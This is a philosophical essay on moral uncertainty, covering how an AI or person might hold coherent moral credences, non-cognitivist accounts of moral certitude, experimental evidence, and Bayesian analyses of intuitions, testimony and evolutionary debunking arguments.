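The order of updates can be a problem for credences too. When an AI becomes certain of what it learns, conditionalization gives the same result in any order. When it only becomes more confident, it needs Jeffrey's rule, and the order can affect the result. For example, a credence of 0.2 that is changed to 0.4 and then to 0.6 ends at 0.6, but if the change to 0.6 comes first, it ends at 0.4. Nissan-Rozen replies that the two sequences involve different evidence, since an argument that lowers a credence from 0.6 to 0.4 is not the argument that raised it from 0.2 to 0.4.

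He suggests measuring a piece of evidence by how much it multiplies the odds, which is the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A piece of evidence that raises the AI's credence from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 2.67, and a second piece that raises it from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies them by 2.25. If the AI receives the second piece first, its credence rises from 0.2 to 0.36, and the other piece then raises it to 0.6, as before. Evidence can't accumulate this way for all-or-nothing judgements, because an argument either overturns such a judgement or leaves it unchanged.

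### What coherence leaves open

An AI whose credences in the three trolley claims were all 0.9 would have to change at least one of them, since they add up to 2.7. It could keep S and N and lower F to 0.2, which would make it 80% confident that pushing the man is permissible. It could keep F and N and lower S to 0.2, which would make it 80% confident that pulling the switch is wrong. Or it could keep S and F and conclude that there is probably a morally significant difference between the two cases. Each of these three sets of credences obeys the axioms, is safe from Dutch books, and has no rival that is sure to be more accurate. But AIs that held them would give conflicting advice about whether to push the man or pull the switch.

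## Can there be moral credences if moral judgements are not beliefs?

Vallinder's case for coherent moral credences assumes that moral judgements are beliefs. Non-cognitivists deny this. They think that someone who judges that eating meat is wrong has an attitude towards eating meat, such as disapproving of it or planning to avoid it. Disapproval is neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious what a moral credence of 0.7 would measure.

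A non-cognitivist could give up on moral credences. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, thinks that A. J. Ayer, who defended an early form of the view, would happily have done so. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that today's leading non-cognitivists accept that people can be more or less sure that an act is right, and want to explain how. Many are quasi-realists, who try to show that a non-cognitivist can talk about moral truth and moral belief much as everyone else does.

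### Smith's challenge

In 2002 Michael Smith argued that attitudes like desire and disapproval have too little structure to capture moral credences. They would have to account separately for certitude (how sure someone is), importance (how wrong she thinks the act is) and robustness (how firmly she holds the view). Suppose Maya is certain that jumping a queue is slightly wrong, and has a credence of 0.4 that eating meat is gravely wrong. If her moral judgements are just disapproval, and the strength of her disapproval measures certitude, she disapproves more of queue-jumping. If it measures importance, she probably disapproves more of eating meat. A single scale of strength can't represent both certitude and importance.

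Disapproval does have another feature that varies, which is how easily it would change. But this corresponds to robustness, and robustness is not certitude. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she has read. She is very sure of her opinion each day, and it never lasts. (They add that Lars Bergström had made Smith's argument in a Swedish textbook about a decade earlier.)

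Cognitivists have an easy answer. Certitude is the strength of Maya's belief, and importance is part of what she believes.

Non-cognitivists could try to account for moral credences by adding a second layer of desire. The strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises could measure how important she thinks promises are, and the strength of her desire to have that desire could measure how sure she is. MacAskill and colleagues object that it seems arbitrary which desire measures importance and which measures certainty. They also imagine a demon who will harm Mary's family unless she desires to keep her promises. She would then very strongly desire to have that desire, but the threat gives her no reason to be surer that keeping promises is right. Desire also has no maximum strength, so although indifference might count as a desire of strength 0, nothing corresponds to a credence of 1.

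### Beliefs about an adviser

Some non-cognitivists answer Smith by arguing that a moral judgement includes a belief. On the simplest version, a utilitarian who judges that a vegetarian diet is right approves of whatever maximises happiness, and believes that a vegetarian diet does so. Her certitude is the strength of the belief, and importance is the strength of the approval. But this certitude is only the probability she gives to a vegetarian diet maximising happiness. She may be sure of that and still doubt that maximising happiness is what matters, and the probability does not reflect this doubt.

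James Lenman's version replaces happiness with an adviser, who is an improved version of the person making the judgement. When Maya wonders whether eating meat is wrong, she is wondering whether an improved Maya, perhaps one who is cleverer and knows all the facts, would disapprove of it. A credence of 0.7 is then 70% confidence that the improved Maya would disapprove, and importance is how strongly she would disapprove. Lenman has to describe the improved Maya without using moral terms, because otherwise the belief about her would be a moral belief, and he is trying to explain credences without moral beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Maya can then be certain what this clever, well-informed person would say and still wonder whether that person would be right. Lenman's number measures uncertainty about a hypothetical person's psychology. Ridge objects that many people who are more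 or less confident in their moral views never think about improved versions of themselves.

In 2007, Ridge had proposed a way to include the missing doubt. On that account, certitude depends both on how sure Maya is that the adviser would approve and on how strongly she wants to do what the adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to absurd results. Suppose her desire to follow the adviser has a strength of 6 and her other desires average 3, so that its relative strength is 2. If she then falls in love and the average rises to 4, the relative strength falls to 1.5, and she becomes less sure of all her moral judgements, although she has not reconsidered any of them. Ridge could use absolute strength instead, but then depression that weakened all her desires would also make her less sure that murder is wrong.

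Ridge now agrees that the account fails, and adds his own example. If he met the adviser and found him dazzling, his desire to follow the adviser's advice would become much stronger, and the account implies that he would therefore become more confident that knowledge is good for its own sake.

### Degrees of being for

*Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli 2012) approaches Smith's challenge through an older difficulty, the Frege–Geach problem. Non-cognitivists have to explain what moral words mean inside longer sentences, even ones as simple as "murder is not wrong". On their view, if Jon thinks murder is wrong, he disapproves of it, and if he thinks it is not wrong, perhaps he tolerates it. But disapproval and tolerance are two attitudes to the same thing, and it is unclear why having both should be inconsistent in the way that believing a claim and its negation is.

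Mark Schroeder's solution is to analyse moral judgements in terms of "being for", a basic attitude that disposes a person to act. To think murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder, and to think it not wrong is to be for *not* blaming them. The two judgements are inconsistent because nobody can both blame people for murder and not blame them for it.

Sepielli noticed that the extra layer also provides the extra scale Smith asked for. Certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how severe the blame is. Someone who is sure that dodging taxes is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming tax dodgers mildly, while someone who half suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a serious wrong is weakly for blaming people who eat it severely. Sepielli concludes that any non-cognitivist theory with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also meet Smith's challenge,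 and that theories without such a chance were not plausible anyway.

Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, accept that the two scales can vary independently but doubt that the first measures confidence. Listlessness tends to weaken all motivation, so a listless person is less strongly for praising charity work than she was, but she need not be any less sure that charity work is right. If the demon threatens to torture someone's family unless she is for praising a practice, she may come to be very strongly for praising it, however much she doubts that the practice is right. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but not be for blaming murderers, because he thinks blame reduces happiness.

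Bykvist and Olson also ask how moral confidence can be compared with confidence about other things. Most people are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. If confidence in arithmetic is a belief and confidence in utilitarianism is a state of being for something, it is hard to see what makes one stronger than the other, even if both scales run from 0 to 1. Schroeder has suggested that ordinary belief is also a kind of being for, so that believing it will rain is being for proceeding as if it will rain. That would make the comparison possible, but Bykvist and Olson reply that it spreads the other problems to all beliefs, so that the demon could affect even someone's confidence about the weather.

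Sepielli needs the scale to have a maximum, which he takes from probability theory. The axioms give a logical truth a probability of 1, so he says that everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming" any given act. Anyone less than certain that breaking promises is wrong is therefore more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" promise-breakers than for blaming them. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, and compare it to being more for "being happy or not being happy" than for being happy. They are right if being for something is like wanting it. A disjunction is true in more cases than one of its parts, so it makes sense to be surer of it, but it rarely makes sense to want it more.

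### Degrees of planning

Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, keeps Sepielli's two layers but replaces the attitude of being for with planning. On his account, Maya's credence that eating meat is wrong is the degree to which she plans to adopt reactive attitudes, such as blame and resentment, towards people who eat it. He chooses plans because they resemble beliefs in ways that desires do not. A person can rationally want to spend the afternoon in the library and also want to stay at home, but it is incoherent to plan to do both, just as it is to believe that one will do both.

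Beddor offers two theories of what a degree of planning is. One is that a plan is a belief about what one will do that also disposes one to try to do it. A credence of 0.8 that eating meat is wrong would then be a credence of 0.8 that one will blame people who eat meat, as long as this credence also disposes one to try to blame them. Such credences should obey the probability axioms because they are ordinary credences. But Maya could be unsure whether she will blame her friends for eating steak simply because she knows she is a coward. This seems different from being unsure whether they are doing wrong.

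The other theory comes from Michael Bratman, who understands planning to do something as a bundle of dispositions to do it, to look for the means of doing it, and to avoid reconsidering whether to do it. Dispositions come in degrees. For example, one statue is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of the cases in which someone drops or strikes it. Similarly, Maya plans to degree 0.8 to blame meat eaters if she would show the relevant dispositions in 80% of some relevant set of cases.

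Beddor draws on an argument by Simon Goldstein that rational degrees of planning, understood like this, obey the probability axioms:

1. No share of cases is below zero.
2. Everyone satisfies a tautology, such as "blaming or not blaming", in every case, and it would be pointless to reconsider whether to do so, so the degree of planning for it is 1.
3. If two acts exclude each other, the share of cases in which someone shows the dispositions for "one or the other" is the sum of the shares for each.

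The last step is open to doubt. Suppose someone is set on going away for the weekend but hasn't decided between the mountains and the sea. In every case she is packing a bag and no longer asks herself whether to go, but is still weighing up the two places, so she doesn't yet have the full set of dispositions for either. Her degree of planning is 1 for "the mountains or the sea" and 0 for each of them, yet she doesn't seem irrational. Beddor himself says that much in the argument is debatable.

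He also considers someone who says that she fully plans to blame meat eaters but has doubts about whether they are doing wrong. On his account this should be incoherent, but it doesn't sound incoherent. He answers that any reason to doubt that eating meat is wrong is also a reason not to blame people for it, so it would be puzzling for anyone to say this. This answer works when the plan rests on moral reasons, but not when the speaker plans to blame meat eaters because the demon has threatened her.

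### Borderline cases and mixed feelings

According to *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* by Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder hold that moral certitude is a degree of belief about how an act should be classified in purely descriptive terms. Suppose Maya condemns cruelty, which she associates with several loosely related features, such as causing pain, indifference and lack of need. Fishing for food has some of these features but not others, so she hesitates to call it cruel. On this account, that hesitation is her moral uncertainty.

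Ridge objects that hesitating over a borderline case is different from being uncertain. If a man has lost about half his hair, we may not know whether to call him bald, but we don't suppose there is a hidden answer or agonise about it. People do agonise over whether they must tell a friend that his wife is unfaithful. Eriksson and Olinder recognise that some people are sure how their standard applies but remain unsure what is right. They treat this uncertainty as a second-order belief that rests on an error, because such people wrongly suppose that their moral judgement represents a fact and so might be mistaken. This is a large concession for a theory meant to explain moral uncertainty.

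Nicholas Makins proposed in 2021 that moral certitude measures ambivalence, the degree to which a person's motivation to do something conflicts with her motivation to avoid doing it. Maya is least certain when she is pulled equally both ways, and becomes more certain as one motivation outweighs the other. This matches how moral doubt often feels. A problem case is a doctor with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients. She may feel strongly pulled both to give the first patient the dose and to withhold it from him, yet be certain that either choice is permissible.

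### Treating moral credences like any others

In his newer proposal, Ridge stops looking for a special moral attitude that comes in degrees. He asks instead what makes it true that someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. Philosophers disagree, but most accounts appeal to the risks she would take on rain. On one popular account, she has that credence if the best overall explanation of her choices assigns it to her. None of this requires the belief to have an internal part with a strength of 0.7, so Ridge argues that a quasi-realist can give the same account of moral credences.

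This requires a way to bet on a moral claim. Ridge's example is a person who believes that she will be punished in the afterlife if she lies and lying is wrong. Whenever she lies, she is betting that lying is not wrong, and her credence can be inferred from how large a benefit it would take to tempt her. An atheist might instead want to do the right thing, whatever that is, so that doing wrong counts as a loss for her. The philosopher James Dreier remarked that neither realists nor quasi-realists can really explain what it would be to "win" a bet on a basic moral claim. Ridge thinks examples like these partly explain this, and that any remaining difficulty is the same for both sides.

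The proposal distinguishes certitude, importance and robustness. It also puts moral and factual confidence on the same scale, so someone can be surer of arithmetic than of utilitarianism. It avoids the demon problem because a threat that changes what someone wants to blame need not change what she would stake on the claim. But Ridge makes some large assumptions. One is that quasi-realists can solve the Frege–Geach problem, since otherwise they can't explain beliefs such as "if lying is wrong, I will be punished". He also accepts that existing quasi-realist theories explain all-or-nothing moral judgements. Those theories therefore fit badly with the view that all beliefs are really credences, and if that view is correct, his solution probably fails.

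His reply is the best, mainly because it doesn't try to turn the strength of a motive into a degree of confidence. But it makes non-cognitivists depend on everyone else's theory of credence, which has unsolved problems. For example, how much someone would bet on one claim depends on her credences in many others, so it is hard to define any credence by bets alone.

### Do the arguments for coherence still apply?

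Even if a non-cognitivist identifies something that comes in degrees, they still need a reason why those degrees should obey the probability axioms. Cohen and colleagues report that Julia Staffel investigated in 2019 how the traditional arguments for coherence carry over to two leading accounts that treat certitude as a feature of an attitude rather than a degree of belief. How well those arguments work depends on what the degrees measure.

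On Lenman's account, the arguments apply without change, because the number is a credence in an ordinary claim about what an adviser would disapprove of. Ridge thinks the Dutch book argument also applies to his proposal, because it gives people a practical reason to bet consistently, whatever kind of mental state produces their bets.

Suppose, however, that Maya is for blaming meat eaters to degree 0.6 and for not blaming them to degree 0.6. Her attitudes conflict, but it isn't clear that a bookmaker could exploit her. A credence of 0.6 makes £0.60 a fair price for a £1 bet because it is an estimate of how likely the bet is to pay. The strength of Maya's attitude to blaming people isn't an estimate of anything, so it doesn't make any price fair.

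The accuracy argument works only if there is a truth value for each credence to be close to. Beddor notes that Goldstein has extended the argument to degrees of intention. One natural way to do this would be to replace the truth value with 1 if the person does what she intends and 0 if she does not. Intentions of 0.5 to blame and 0.5 not to blame would then be closer to both possible outcomes than intentions of 0.6 and 0.6, as with credences. But the reason for caring about closeness carries over less easily than the mathematics. Closeness to the truth matters for beliefs because beliefs are supposed to be true. If Maya has only a weak intention to blame someone and then does blame him, she has not made a mistake that a stronger intention would have avoided.

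### Do people's moral judgements add up?

Cohen and colleagues asked instead whether people's moral judgements behave more like beliefs or desires. They tested this using a difference in how the two add up. If someone is certain that the hot drink will be either tea or coffee, her confidence in tea and her confidence in coffee should add up to 100%. The strengths of her desires don't have to, since she may badly want both, or neither.

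In their first experiment, 389 people aged 18 to 35 considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a big trip to India or to South America. Each participant saw only one option from any dilemma, such as going to India, and moved a slider between "not at all" and "very much" to show how much they believed they would do it or how much they wanted to. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, added the average ratings for the two options in each dilemma, and measured how far the total was from 100. Across 76 dilemmas, the totals for desires were significantly further from 100 than those for beliefs, and the importance of the dilemma made no detectable difference.

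The second experiment, with 355 people, added 20 moral dilemmas. In one, refugees from Africa seek to enter your country, which can admit them or send them back. One group rated how appropriate an option was (the Hebrew word used for "appropriate" has a moral connotation), while two other groups rated beliefs or desires about non-moral dilemmas.

| What participants rated | Average distance of the total from 100 |
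|---|---|
| Beliefs | 7.04 |
| Moral judgements | 10.75 |
| Desires | 16.62 |

Moral judgements were significantly closer to 100 than desires were, and did not differ significantly from beliefs. A statistical model in which moral judgements resemble beliefs predicted the data about 9.6 times better than one in which they resemble desires. However, a direct test of whether moral judgements and beliefs were alike was inconclusive.

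In the third experiment, 717 people rated beliefs, desires or moral judgements about the same 21 moral dilemmas. As the researchers predicted, desires about moral matters added up better than desires about holidays. They had expected this because they thought people would want an outcome roughly to the extent that they judged it right. The average desire for an option was also correlated with the average moral judgement about it, while beliefs about what would happen were correlated with neither.

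Cohen and colleagues think these results are unsurprising if moral judgements are beliefs and harder for non-cognitivists to explain. But the third experiment also weakens the evidence from the second. If even desires come close to adding up when the subject is moral, moral judgements may have done better than desires in the second experiment because the dilemmas were different, not because moral judgements are like beliefs. A non-cognitivist can also explain the correlation simply, by saying that the moral judgement is a kind of desire.

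The experiments also can't show whether any individual's confidence adds up to 100, because no participant rated both sides of a dilemma. If half the participants would give 80 to both options and the other half would give 20 to both, the averages would be 50 and 50, which add up to 100, although each person's own ratings would add up to 160 or 40. The question is also ambiguous. Someone who says it is "very much" appropriate to admit refugees may mean that she is very sure (certitude) or that admitting them would be very good (importance), and Smith's challenge requires us to separate the two.

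Even a perfect fit with the probability axioms would only show how people think, not how they ought to think. People's confidence in factual claims also strays from the axioms, and few people reject the axioms for that reason. The experiments make it harder to dismiss moral credences as a philosopher's invention, but they don't give Maya a reason to change her ratings of 80 and 80.

### If there are no moral facts

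Some philosophers accept the cognitivist view that moral judgements are beliefs, but doubt that there are independent moral facts for them to match. Error theorists think that claims such as "eating meat is wrong" are meant to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so all such claims are false. A convinced error theorist has a credence of 0 that eating meat is wrong and 0 that donating to charity is right. These credences are coherent, but they can't be used to decide whether to eat meat or donate to charity.

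Few people are that sure of error theory. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.6 that there are moral facts, and a credence of 0.7 that eating meat is wrong if there are. Her overall credence that it is wrong is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The remaining 0.58 includes 0.4 for the possibility that nothing is right or wrong, so her credence that eating meat is morally permissible is only 0.18. Reporting only the 0.42 would hide that most of her doubt is about whether there are moral facts, rather than about meat.

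An error theorist could keep the 0.7 as a credence conditional on there being moral facts. Conditional credences are usually defined as ratios, though, and if her credence in moral facts is exactly 0, this means dividing by zero. She can avoid the problem by being very slightly unsure of error theory, or by treating conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. It is less clear what would justify the 0.7. If she thinks that people's moral intuitions have nothing to do with moral facts, she has little reason to think that the facts, if there were any, would agree with those intuitions.

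Relativists hold that moral truths depend on the standards of a person or a society. If "wrong" means "forbidden by my society's standards", Maya can be unsure what those standards are or whether they apply to eating meat, and a good survey might help her. But someone who knows exactly what her society forbids may still wonder whether eating meat is wrong, even though on this view she has nothing left to be unsure about.

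Similar problems arise if moral truths depend on the speaker's own preferences. In *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, Schwarz discusses a later proposal of Beddor's on which people's moral beliefs depend on their beliefs about the world and their actual preferences. He objects that anyone who knew her own beliefs and preferences could not then be morally uncertain, yet people who know both are often unsure what they ought to do. Using the shared preferences of everyone in the conversation doesn't help, because the theory would still imply that anyone who knew what she believed could not be morally uncertain.

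Mind-dependent views allow more uncertainty if they appeal to idealised minds. Suppose that eating meat is wrong if and only if Maya would condemn it after learning all the facts and reflecting carefully. She can't carry out that reflection in full, so she can be quite uncertain about where it would lead. This resembles Lenman's proposal, except that the claim about the improved Maya now makes the moral judgement true. Beddor reports a problem that Andy Egan pointed out in a related debate. It seems coherent for Maya to say "even if my view survived all that reflection, it might be mistaken", but on this view she would be contradicting herself.

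Schwarz suggests describing people as having credences in combinations of factual and moral claims, as if there were moral facts, and then explaining how that description can fit a world that contains only ordinary facts. Vallinder's pairs of possible worlds and moral theories would be one way to carry out the first step. Schwarz offers the idea only as a hunch and doesn't attempt the second step. If someone could complete the second step, people who believe in moral facts and people who don't could use the same credences.

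### What changes for an AI

Whatever moral judgements are, nobody doubts that Maya has beliefs, desires and plans. Whether an AI has any of these is disputed, so when a language model gives a probability of 0.7 that eating meat is wrong, we also have to ask whether the number measures anything in the model.

A model could meet part of Lenman's account without wanting anything, by estimating what a clever, well-informed adviser would disapprove of. But on Lenman's view a moral judgement also includes a favourable attitude towards following the adviser, and without that attitude the 0.7 is only a forecast of someone else's opinion. Accounts based on blame are even harder to apply to a model. Under the dispositional theory of planning, a model's credence that eating meat is wrong might be the share of relevant conversations in which it shows the dispositions that go with blaming people for eating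 meat. A developer could lower that share by training the model to be more polite. The model would then be less inclined to blame people, but not necessarily less sure that they are doing wrong, which is a version of Bykvist and Olson's point about listlessness.

Ridge's approach is easier to apply to an AI, since on some versions of it a credence is whatever best explains a pattern of choices. If a model outputs 0.7 but takes risks that would make sense only at 0.2, those versions give us reason to doubt that its credence is 0.7. They still require the AI to have something like preferences, because an agent that doesn't care about any outcome has nothing to gain or lose by betting on a moral claim.

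## What could count as evidence for a moral claim?

Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.5 that eating meat is wrong. Bayesians have a simple test for whether an observation should change that. An observation E supports a claim M only if E is more likely given M than given M's rivals. The ratio of the two likelihoods measures the strength of the support, because it multiplies the odds:

P(M | E) / P(¬M | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | ¬M)] × [P(M) / P(¬M)].

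An AI that starts with 1:1 odds that eating meat is wrong should move to 3:1, a credence of 0.75, when it observes evidence E that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If E is equally likely either way, the AI's credence should stay at 0.5.

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo compares moral intuitions to medical tests. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.2 that a patient has a disease. The test is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 30% of people who don't, so after a positive result the doctor's credence should be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. The doctor can check those rates by testing people who definitely have the disease and people who definitely don't, but where such rates could come from in ethics is less clear. Basic moral truths could not have been false, but Yeo interprets the likelihoods as what it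 is rational to expect when we are unsure about morality.

### Where moral evidence might come from

Philosophers often appeal to intuitions about cases, such as the sense that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. Yeo treats the intuition, not the belief that pushing is wrong, as the evidence, because using a belief as evidence for itself would count the same grounds twice. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that pushing is wrong, and thinks she had a 90% chance of having the intuition if it is wrong and 10% if it isn't. Her credence should then rise to 0.9.

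Those likelihoods are reasonable only if something connects intuitions to moral truth. *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions* (Sinhababu, 2022) surveys several proposals for this connection. Michael Huemer thinks we grasp moral truths by the same kind of intuition that gives us mathematical truths. The connection is easier to explain if moral truths depend on our attitudes, as Hume thought. Feeling disapproval could then be as good a guide to vice as enjoying food is to what tastes good.

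Testimony fits the Bayesian rule for learning well because the AI learns an ordinary fact, namely that a certain person said a certain thing. In Vallinder's example, someone reports that it is wrong to pull the switch that diverts a trolley. A listener who thinks this person is reliable should become more confident in that claim and in Kantian ethics, and less confident in utilitarianism. This only requires that the speaker be more likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Adopting the speaker's credence would require much more trust. We can justify such trust in a weather forecaster by checking past forecasts, but moral advisers have little or no comparable record.

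Emotions can also be evidence. Someone who feels guilty after eating a steak should become more confident that it was wrong, if she thinks guilt is more common after wrong acts than after permissible ones. If she thinks guilt merely keeps people obedient, it gives her no reason to change her mind. Vallinder adds that the guilt has to be at least somewhat surprising. Someone who was certain she would feel guilty had already taken the feeling into account in her credence.

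Simplicity works differently because it is a feature of a theory, not something anyone observes. Sepielli notes that philosophers tend to find a theory with one fundamental factor more plausible than a theory with two. If they are right, and well-being is at least one of the things that matter, utilitarianism becomes more probable. A Bayesian would usually include this preference in the initial credences, but it leads towards the truth only if the true moral theory is likely to be simple. In science, one reason to prefer simple theories is that they have often gone on to make successful predictions. It is unclear what the corresponding reason would be in ethics.

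Vallinder suggests that moral theories might have a track record too. Jeremy Bentham used his utilitarianism to defend freedom of expression, equal rights for women, animal rights and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, and to oppose the death penalty. Many of these views were unpopular at the time, but most people now think he was right. Kant opposed homosexuality, thought husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects, and held that killing children born out of wedlock is permissible. If we treat today's opinions as data, utilitarianism seems to have predicted them better than Kant's theory did.

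Vallinder offers this only as an illustration. The difference may reflect the two men's temperaments more than their theories, and a fair comparison would include everything they wrote. Most people also still reject some implications of utilitarianism. Moreover, today's opinions are evidence only if they track moral truth. Perhaps people became more liberal because their societies became richer and safer, or because many of them stood to gain. If opinion would have changed in the same way whatever the moral truth was, Bentham's record shows only that he anticipated the change.

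### Evolution and the origin of intuitions

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) raises a similar problem for nearly all our moral intuitions. Most people think that they have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Natural selection would favour creatures with these tendencies. Street thinks selection acted mainly on basic feelings, such as the feeling that a threat to one's offspring demands a response, and that these feelings then shaped our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, males might sometimes feel called on to kill another male's young.

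She argues against the view that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. If natural selection had no relation to those truths, she says, letting it shape our moral judgments would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Any judgments that turned out to be true would be true only by luck.

A defender of independent truths could say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise what they ought to do. Street thinks it is simpler to say that a tendency to help those who help you is useful whether or not you ought to help them, just as pulling your hand away from a hot surface is useful. She also doubts that careful reflection can correct for evolution's influence, because people reflect by testing some of their value judgements against others, which evolution has also influenced.

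Yeo shows what this kind of argument does to a credence. The person with the intuition about pushing started at 0.5 and rose to 0.9. What she should believe next depends on what she learns about the intuition's origin:

| What she learns | Chance of the intuition if pushing is wrong | Chance if it is not wrong | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| She could easily have lacked the intuition even if pushing is wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
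| She could easily have had it even if pushing is not wrong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| It was equally likely either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the intuition no longer counts as evidence, so her credence returns to 0.5. She has no new reason to think that pushing is permissible. Her credence would fall below 0.5 only if the intuition were more common when the claim is false than when it is true. Yeo also points out that the argument has no effect on someone who never gave the intuition more weight than its origin justifies.

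Some philosophers doubt that natural selection explains our moral beliefs at all, but Dale (2022) defends that premise in *The evolution of moral belief*. The worry that moral intuitions are unreliable doesn't depend on evolution, however. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* cites Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that most ordinary moral intuitions are unreliable because of biases, such as the effect of the order in which people receive information.

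The best-known reply is that evolution may have led us to moral truths by accident. It favours beliefs that promote survival, and survival is generally good, so many of those beliefs are true. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, compares this to telling an optometrist who doubts your colour vision that the chair is blue and looks blue to you, so your eyes must be fine. But she thinks the debunker has a problem too. If we may assume some moral truths, such as that pain is bad, we can use them to correct our other moral beliefs. Without any such assumptions, we have no grounds for thinking that evolution has led us away from the truth. Evolution also favoured useful beliefs about cliffs and tigers, and those are mostly true. To say that morality is different, the debunker has to assume that what is right is not just whatever helps us reproduce, which is itself a moral claim.

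Vavova is right that the debunker needs this assumption, but it is a weak one that almost everybody accepts. Showing that an intuition is poor evidence also requires less than showing that it is mistaken, just as we can stop relying on a witness who slept through a crime without knowing who committed it.

Yeo suggests treating the dispute as a matter of degree. Suppose someone thinks that well-being is good and that evolution tends to favour beliefs that promote it. Learning that natural selection favoured the belief that parents should put their own children first might then raise her credence in that belief from 0.5 to 0.6, even if her intuition adds no evidence. Defenders of the reply usually say that the link between survival and goodness may be weak, so it would rarely justify a credence as high as 0.9.

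### Persistent disagreement

People have also long disagreed about morality. Many past societies thought that genocide or slavery was permissible. Sinhababu points out that when one method of forming beliefs leads people to contradictory conclusions, some of those conclusions must be false, even if we don't know which. If the method leads 60% of people to think a practice is permissible and 40% to think it isn't, at most 60% of those beliefs are true. If people divide evenly, the method is no more reliable than tossing a coin.

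*Choose*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that people seem to give too much weight to the morality they learned first. A Bayesian should reach the same credence whichever evidence comes first. But people who grow up with one culture's morality and later learn about many others don't usually become as uncertain as someone who began with no culture's view. To justify their confidence, they would have to explain why their own upbringing was more reliable than other people's, or stop applying their moral claims to all times and places.

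Some of this disagreement is about facts. Two people with the same moral theory may disagree about whether a medical treatment is required because they disagree about whether it is safe. However, Sinhababu notes that moral beliefs can also lead to false beliefs about facts, as when people claimed that women had inferior minds in order to justify treating them unequally.

A better reply is that the two sides may have formed their beliefs in different ways. If those who defended slavery relied on self-interest and those who opposed it relied on careful reasoning, the disagreement is no reason to distrust careful reasoning. But both sides usually think they are the careful ones, so this reply needs independent evidence about how each side reached its view.

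### Can one moral truth be evidence for another?

Philosophers also use moral claims as evidence for other moral claims, as when doubts about the doctrine of double effect make it more likely that pushing the man is permissible. Sepielli's worry that basic moral truths may all be equally accessible applies here. We normally use evidence to learn about something that is harder to know directly, as when a doctor relies on a test because she can't see the disease. But if the doctrine is no easier to know than the claims it might support or undermine, we have no basis for treating it as the evidence and them as the conclusions, rather than the reverse.

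The choice of which claim to treat as settled affects the credence. Someone who starts with the doctrine as settled may become confident that pushing is wrong, while someone already settled on pushing being permissible will become less confident in the doctrine.

Yeo avoids part of the problem by using the fact that a person has a certain intuition as evidence. That fact is not a moral truth, and the person can know it without knowing whether the intuition is correct. But she still needs to know how likely she was to have the intuition if it is correct. Sepielli leaves open which mechanisms give people moral knowledge, while Sinhababu proposes a way to measure how reliable such mechanisms are.

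### From reliable processes to moral conclusions

In Sinhababu's method, we sort the processes that produce beliefs by how they work, measure what proportion of each process's beliefs are true, and adjust our credences in moral claims to match. We don't need to know any moral truths to begin, because we can measure a process's reliability by checking its non-moral beliefs or by looking for contradictions.

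He defends the move from one subject to another with two examples. Ed believes that freezing his head will let a future society revive him, and admits that this is wishful thinking. Ed's defence, which is clearly a bad one, is that wishful thinking has never misled him about frozen heads, though he knows it has misled him about sport, investing and love. Galileo, on the other hand, was right to trust his telescope about Jupiter's moons, although people had tested it only on distant things on Earth.

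One of Sinhababu's moral examples involves large numbers. People often place a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line, when it should be almost next to the thousand. In another study, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The median answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the same process produces both results, we should distrust our moral intuitions about very large harms.

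His other example leads to a positive conclusion. People are good at judging what their experiences are like, such as how bright a colour looks or how loud a sound seems. Some philosophers think this kind of introspection also tells us that pleasure is good. Suppose they are right, and all other basic moral beliefs come from emotional reactions that lead people to contradict each other. We should then trust the belief about pleasure, distrust the rest, and so accept hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only basic good. Sinhababu presents this as a hypothesis for scientists to test.

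The inference from reliability about non-moral matters to reliability about moral ones is weakest in this positive case. Light from Jupiter's moons passes through a lens just as light from a ship does, so there was good reason to expect the telescope to work for both. Nobody has a similar explanation of how introspection could detect goodness. We may learn through introspection that pleasure feels pleasant, but get the belief that pleasure is good from somewhere else, possibly natural selection. *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* describes beliefs about well-being as prime candidates for debunking.

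Introspection might be reliable about everything, or it might be reliable about brightness and loudness but always wrong about goodness, as an error theorist would say. A perfect record on brightness and loudness is equally likely on both hypotheses, so by the Bayesian test it favours neither. We can prefer the first only because we already expect a process to work similarly across subjects. Sinhababu accepts that this expectation could fail. He mentions a proposal that the process by which people correctly detect other humans also makes them believe in gods. If there are no gods, its success with humans would be a misleading guide to its reliability about gods. He replies that people who bet against induction usually lose. That is a fair reason to give his conclusion some weight, but not to give the belief about pleasure the same credence as a belief about brightness.

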